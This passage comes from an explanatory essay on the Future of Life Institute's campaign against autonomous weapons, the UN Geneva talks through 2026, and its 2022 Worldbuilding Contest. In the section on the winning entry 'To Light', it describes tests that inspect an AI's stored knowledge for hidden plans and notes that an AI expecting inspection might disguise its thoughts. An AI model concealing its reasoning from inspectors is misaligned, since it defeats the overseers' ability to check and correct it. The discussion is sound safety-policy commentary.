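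This does not mean the majorities in the Ipsos polls have disappeared. Ipsos asked about using autonomous weapons in war, while Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system attacking soldiers on a battlefield. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions tended to rate that system lower, and the researchers think the link would probably be stronger for an offensive weapon.

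Jungherr and colleagues' least expected result was that people who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more favourable to its military use, which is awkward for anyone who campaigns with fear. They suggest that some of these people may regard AI as powerful, assume that other countries are arming themselves with it, and conclude that their own should too. In an American survey that Horowitz and colleagues cite, support for developing AI for warfare was 30%, but it rose to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. A viewer could therefore find *Slaughterbots* entirely convincing and conclude that their own country should build the drones first, though nobody has tested how many did.

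### From the first screening to the General Assembly

In the week Russell showed his film in Geneva, Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined a list of 22 states that wanted an outright ban, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, also supported a ban. France and Germany proposed a weaker measure, a political declaration that people must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks, but made little progress. The Group of Governmental Experts agreed only to continue talks. Russell told Crowder that even this was "a small victory", since some people had feared that a state would use the consensus rule to stop them.

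The new supporters appeared in the same week as the film, but this is weak evidence that the film persuaded them. Governments usually settle their positions before a meeting, and a bloc of that size needs time to agree on a statement. Russell had found in 2015, well before he had a film to show, that some states were already on his side.

FLI had timed the sequel for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but the conference did not start treaty negotiations, and five years later states were still arguing about whether to begin them. Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty also turned to other parts of the UN. In July 2023 the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human oversight. That December the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, put autonomous weapons on its agenda for the following year. Bonnie Docherty,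 a human rights lawyer at Harvard, told Scientific American that this was an important step after about a decade of little progress.

Several things besides the films could account for the growing support. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been lobbying governments since 2013 and could show them favourable polls. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported one from ten European countries, in which almost three in four people wanted their governments to work for a treaty. The Red Cross added its support in 2021, and on that occasion FLI clearly followed the Red Cross.

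War probably mattered more than either film. By 2024 Russell thought it "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine had moved to fully autonomous weapons. A defence ministry that had dismissed the film as science fiction could now watch small drones, with or without a human pilot, carry out real attacks every day.

All of these causes push in the same direction, and they overlap in time. To isolate the film's effect, a historian would need something like Reagan's diary, written by a minister or delegate whose government then changed its position. Without that, the most defensible claim is that *Slaughterbots* gave journalists a vivid way to cover a dull negotiation, and that the attention may have made the campaign's other work easier.

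### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in the year Guterres had set as his deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban.

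*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so its judgements are partisan, but it records specific changes to the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the important words in square brackets to mark them as disputed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

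On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. During the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

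Opinions of the result differed. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward". FLI's Tegmark complained that states had decided it was enough to talk about the problem "for the 14th year". The optimists have a point, because governments now have a text to produce and a date for it, but they removed the wording that would have committed them to a treaty.

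### Why most states were not enough

The CCW works by consensus, so the support of nearly 100 of its 128 members was not enough to keep the word "negotiate", though a share above three-quarters would easily win a vote in the General Assembly. Winning over another thirty undecided governments would bring a treaty no closer if Russia still refused. The mandate keeps the consensus rule for the next two years, so Russia or the United States can also block any text the talks produce.

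In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 52% of Americans and 59% of Russians already opposed using autonomous weapons, although the Russian sample was better off than the country as a whole. Their governments resisted binding rules anyway, which limits what a film can achieve by changing public opinion. To secure binding rules at the UN talks in Geneva, *Slaughterbots* would have had to persuade officials in Moscow and Washington, who had military reasons to disagree with it and did not need their publics' permission.

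Russell told Crowder that the chance of a ban within ten years was less than even, and that governments might settle for something weaker, such as an informal moratorium or an exchange of information about new weapons. His estimate seems realistic, since the ten years end in December 2027 and the CCW is unlikely to finish before then. Even meeting its 2028 target would not guarantee a ban. Meanwhile, the United States has promoted something close to the weaker outcome he described, a declaration on the responsible military use of AI with voluntary guidelines. It hosted the declaration's first full meeting in March 2024.

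Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Docherty, who helped negotiate the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, has said such talks tend to move fairly quickly once they begin. No single state could veto the result, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Russia and the United States could stay out and keep building autonomous weapons in any number, which is the outcome Russell made the film to prevent. Members could still ban their own factories from making the weapons and require drone manufacturers to check who is placing large orders.

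## The 2022 Worldbuilding Contest

In January 2022, a few weeks after releasing its second film about killer drones, FLI offered prizes for accounts of a future in which advanced AI had turned out well. It asked entrants to use worldbuilding, which means constructing a detailed, internally consistent fictional world. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), a podcast interview with two organizers, Aguirre gave *Star Wars* as an example. Its universe has easy faster-than-light travel but no AI much smarter than a person, and viewers would be surprised to see something from *Star Trek* in it. The contest applied the same method to the real world in 2045.

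### Why FLI wanted hopeful stories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The post listed four aims: to encourage people to think more positively about the future, to find policy ideas, to find collaborators outside FLI's existing network, and to find a better way to explain itself to the public. FLI said that several of its policy initiatives had begun at an earlier worldbuilding event, the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit.

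The interest in messaging came from a worry about the fear that vivid pictures of disaster can cause. A dystopian film makes a disaster easy to imagine, and FLI thought people might then turn against the technology altogether because the disaster was possible, without asking how probable it was. That reaction would have counted as success for *Slaughterbots*, but it was a problem for AI in general because FLI describes promoting the beneficial use of powerful technologies as half of its mission.

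The usual advice is to pair a warning with a solution, but FLI argued that people also need to know what they would gain, because telling them how much can be done to reduce a risk gives them no reason to accept any risk at all. FLI complained that hardly anyone had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain.

The studies of *The Day After* only partly support this theory, since the film hardly changed the policies people wanted. AI was a much newer subject in 2022 than nuclear war was in 1983, so opinion about it may have been easier to change.

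Aguirre's other, simpler reason was that parents who imagine only the terrible things that could happen to their children will protect them but won't be great parents, because they will never think about opportunities. Yelizarova thought a good future was harder to invent than a bad one, because the author has to supply answers to some of the hardest problems of the present.

### What entrants had to do

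The rules called for a world in which, by 2045, AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming the economy sector by sector. In this world, the United States, the EU and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The world had to be plausible and appealing to live in, but it did not have to be the most probable future.

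Yelizarova defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task. Aguirre admitted to "a little bit of tension" between such a powerful technology and a world that otherwise looked much like the present. He saw it as part of the entrants' job to explain how the two could coexist.

Each entry had four parts. Entrants wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life and a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with two events and one statistic for every year. They also made a piece of art, music or video and answered 14 questions about how their world worked. The two questions most relevant to policy were how people had kept AGI safe and how they had avoided an arms race to build it. Each of those two answers had to be shorter than 250 words.

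According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries took part, and 20 teams became finalists. The Millennium Project, whose team shared fourth place, put the number of registrations at about 500, so most of those who signed up never finished. The compulsory artwork may have been one reason, since several people on the forum said they could write but would struggle to make anything else.

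FLI's launch post offered "$100,000+" in prizes, while its later page on the finished contest lists "up to $100,000". The individual prizes totaled $60,000: $20,000 for the winner, $10,000 for each of the two runners-up, $2,000 for each of five third-place entries, and $1,000 for each of ten fourth-place entries. The judges could add up to $10,000 at their discretion. Team bonuses presumably made up the difference, since Aguirre said that a team of five would receive double. The later page gives only the maximum, so the amount FLI paid is uncertain.

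### Two of the winning worlds

Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland with a background in analytic philosophy, won first prize with *To Light*. In *Imagine*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the entry, Yass recalled being drawn to the contest by people who said nobody could satisfy its rules. In the entry's world, by 2045, dove-shaped drones are handing out a pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. People can move their minds into a sturdier form, and some live in vast structures around the sun. The main remaining conflict is over those who refuse the pill and will therefore die.

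Yass's answer on safety starts from the fear that an AI system will one day make its own plans and nobody will be able to turn it off. Researchers therefore have to discover what it intends before they release it. They learn to find where the system stores its knowledge and decode the format, so they can question it without its knowing and get the answers it would give itself. Yass calls this "demoncatting", from "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory". A test might reveal, for instance, that an AI expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release.

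The same test is meant to prevent an arms race, because a result like that frightens the world into forming a global alliance that develops AGI jointly. Virtual reality makes the alliance easier to run. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in virtual reality, wearing ordinary-looking glasses. Yass suggested that rivals might find it impossible to race when they are all "essentially in the same room".

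A government could act on the testing proposal without believing anything else in the story. It could pay for research into reading what AI systems know and require developers to use the results before a release. But Yass warned that the method might be very hard to apply to large language models, which learn to lie before they learn to care about the truth. Developers have kept building these models. Yass has also conceded that an AI expecting inspection might disguise its thoughts, so a reassuring result would not prove that it was safe.

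The alliance is less convincing, because a frightening test result gives every government a reason to cooperate but also a reason to continue in secret in case the others do. Yass told FLI that people probably could not build such an alliance yet.

*Core Central*, which shared second place, came from seven researchers at two Cambridge institutes, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In CSER's summary, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a supercomputer under Antarctica runs an AGI called Core Central, which directs a network of regional "Cores" that help govern most of the world. People rarely deal with the Cores directly and instead meet friendly embodied "Avatars", which work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

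The Cambridge team's main answer on safety is more funding for alignment research, which aims to give AI systems goals that match what people want. In the team's scenario, this funding rises enormously from the late 2020s. Soon after the Cores appear, a new UN agency also begins checking that Core Central takes account of the values of many cultures.

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published notes on three winning worlds, including how this one avoids a race. A few AI systems get out of control, and the scares push governments to cooperate. They pass rules requiring AI to be aligned and explainable, and impose sanctions on countries that refuse.

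The Cambridge team's world ends up with a single AGI. In another interview, for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, team member John Burden said that two AGIs with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity. Countries join the system because they see others benefiting from it, and the timeline stops just before they vote on whether to merge into one state. This ending kept the team barely within the rules, because Aguirre had excluded a world government.

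More money for alignment research is the most useful suggestion here, because any government can act on it alone. Sanctions work best against weak countries, but the United States and China are the most likely to build AGI. Enforcing a law that requires AI to be aligned also takes someone who can tell whether a system is aligned.

The UN agency has worse problems. An AI system created it, and it opened only after the Cores were running. Some of its inspectors are Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores. Burden acknowledged that so much centralization carried a risk of totalitarianism, and hoped that people and the AI would keep each other in check.

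In BlueDot's third world, *Peace Through Prophecy*, American and Chinese military AI start a brief war that sinks a few ships, after which governments agree on how to handle misaligned AI. In all three of these hopeful futures, a scare helps bring governments together. The note-taker found the exercise "less helpful than I thought it would be" and gave up trying to understand what a Core was. Entrants had fewer than 250 words for each answer, which was hardly enough to explain a policy in the detail needed to adopt it.

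### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Many comments on the launch post criticized the rules. Some readers expected AGI to lead within a couple of years to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and then to a "singularity", a change too fast and complete to predict. They could not see how, five years after AGI arrived, AI would still be spreading one sector at a time and the great powers would still be in balance. One commenter concluded that no story could be both plausible and consistent with the rules.

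A commenter, Rohin, replied with a calculation. Under one influential definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and "AGI" means the AI of that moment, then four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by two years of the fast one, so AGI exists for six years before the singularity.

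Czynski, the contest's harshest critic, answered that even this would cause moderate to major disruption in geopolitics. That seems right, since Rohin had shown that the five years were possible but had not explained why the balance of power would survive them. The calculation also uses a weaker definition of AGI than Yelizarova's. An AI as good as a human at every task could also do AI research, which might shorten the schedule.

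One of the organizers said they wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and had kept the rest of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time. The organizer pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus saw about a 20% chance that the step to superintelligence would take more than five years. This is a fair argument that the scenario was possible, but it also implies that forecasters thought a faster change was about four times as likely.

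The contest rules require AGI to arrive by 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave 2029 as his median forecast in a September 2025 interview. On that timeline, the world would have to stay recognizable for 16 years after AGI arrived instead of five.

Kokotajlo objected to the assumptions the contest encouraged, not to its dates or its request for a good future. Whether the future is good depends partly on things nobody can control, such as how hard alignment turns out to be, how fast AI improves and whether a small disaster gives warning of a large one. Authors who need a happy ending will assume that all of these turn out favorably.

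Kokotajlo compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would have imagined a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, better masks and vaccines, and a public that obeyed lockdowns. A government that planned from those stories might have imposed a lockdown harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage but too mild to control the virus. Kokotajlo wanted judges to mark down entries written "on easy mode". Authors could still describe very difficult actions, because people can at least attempt those.

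An organizer agreed that the interesting stories were those in which people succeed through their own choices rather than luck, and promised to consider changing the rules. Jackson Wagner, a finalist whose world relied on prediction markets and better government, admitted making those reforms look effortless when they were really "a bit of a longshot", but hoped the story would inspire people to do the work. Wagner also found many of the entries surprisingly gloomy about corporations and the climate, yet too optimistic about AI, because the entrants seemed unaware that alignment was a hard problem.

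The winning teams did know, but Kokotajlo's objection still applies to them. *Core Central* depends on runaway AI systems that alarm the world without destroying it, which is the kind of lucky warning he had in mind. Yass has a better defence because the researchers in *To Light* look for the warning themselves, but they still need the test to work on the first dangerous system and governments to believe the result.

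Czynski thought the whole project dishonest. Czynski argued that a good future would frighten people today, just as the present would frighten Benjamin Franklin, so a search for visions that sound pleasant would produce only propaganda. Czynski also considered it harmful to use fiction as evidence when choosing real projects. Another commenter, who had no connection with FLI, replied that a very specific and unlikely story can still be a good way to describe a goal. The commenter gave the example of a company that planned to build private rockets and settle Mars, whose business plan would once have read like science fiction. This is a reasonable defence of the contest as a way to choose aims, but a weaker defence of it as a way to find policies that would achieve them.

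### What came of the contest

FLI began taking the idea to screenwriters before it announced the winners. In *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) describes a panel on 8 June called "From Slaughterbots to Utopias", which Aguirre attended with Emilia Javorsky, who ran FLI's campaign on autonomous weapons. Hollywood, Health and Society, a programme that advises television writers, hosted the panel. It then held a contest with FLI and the Writers Guild of America East for the first episode of a series set in a future most people would like to live in. The script also had to explain how the world got there.

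In 2023 FLI made *Imagine A World*, a podcast with the creators of eight of the entries. Its host told listeners that warning about risk is most powerful "when it's paired with hope", which was the idea behind the contest. The series let the winners explain their ideas, and much of what is clear about Yass's test comes from it. *Imagine A World* notes, however, that FLI did not endorse any of the ideas.

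The contest seems to have reached few people who weren't already interested. The Millennium Project reported that its video had received more than 1,000 visits, a tiny fraction of the audience for *Slaughterbots*. The contest also seems to have had mixed success in finding new collaborators. Yass worked alone and far from the usual institutions, but the *Core Central* team already studied the future of AI and existential risk professionally.

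FLI's page on the finished contest does not attribute any policy to an entry. It mentions the podcast and other media work, and describes real-world initiatives only as something the entries might inspire. An entry could have influenced someone at FLI without anybody recording it, but the contest has no documented results comparable to the initiatives FLI traced to its 2019 summit.

In 2022 an organizer told the forum that the contest was the first step in a larger programme, which would go on to explore more radical futures. FLI's later contests returned to risk instead. In 2024 it held a contest about superintelligence, a subject the 2022 rules had left little room for. *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* asked entrants to explain what superintelligence is and "the risks of developing such a technology". In 2025 the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000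 for digital media to spread the ideas of an essay on the dangers of advanced AI.
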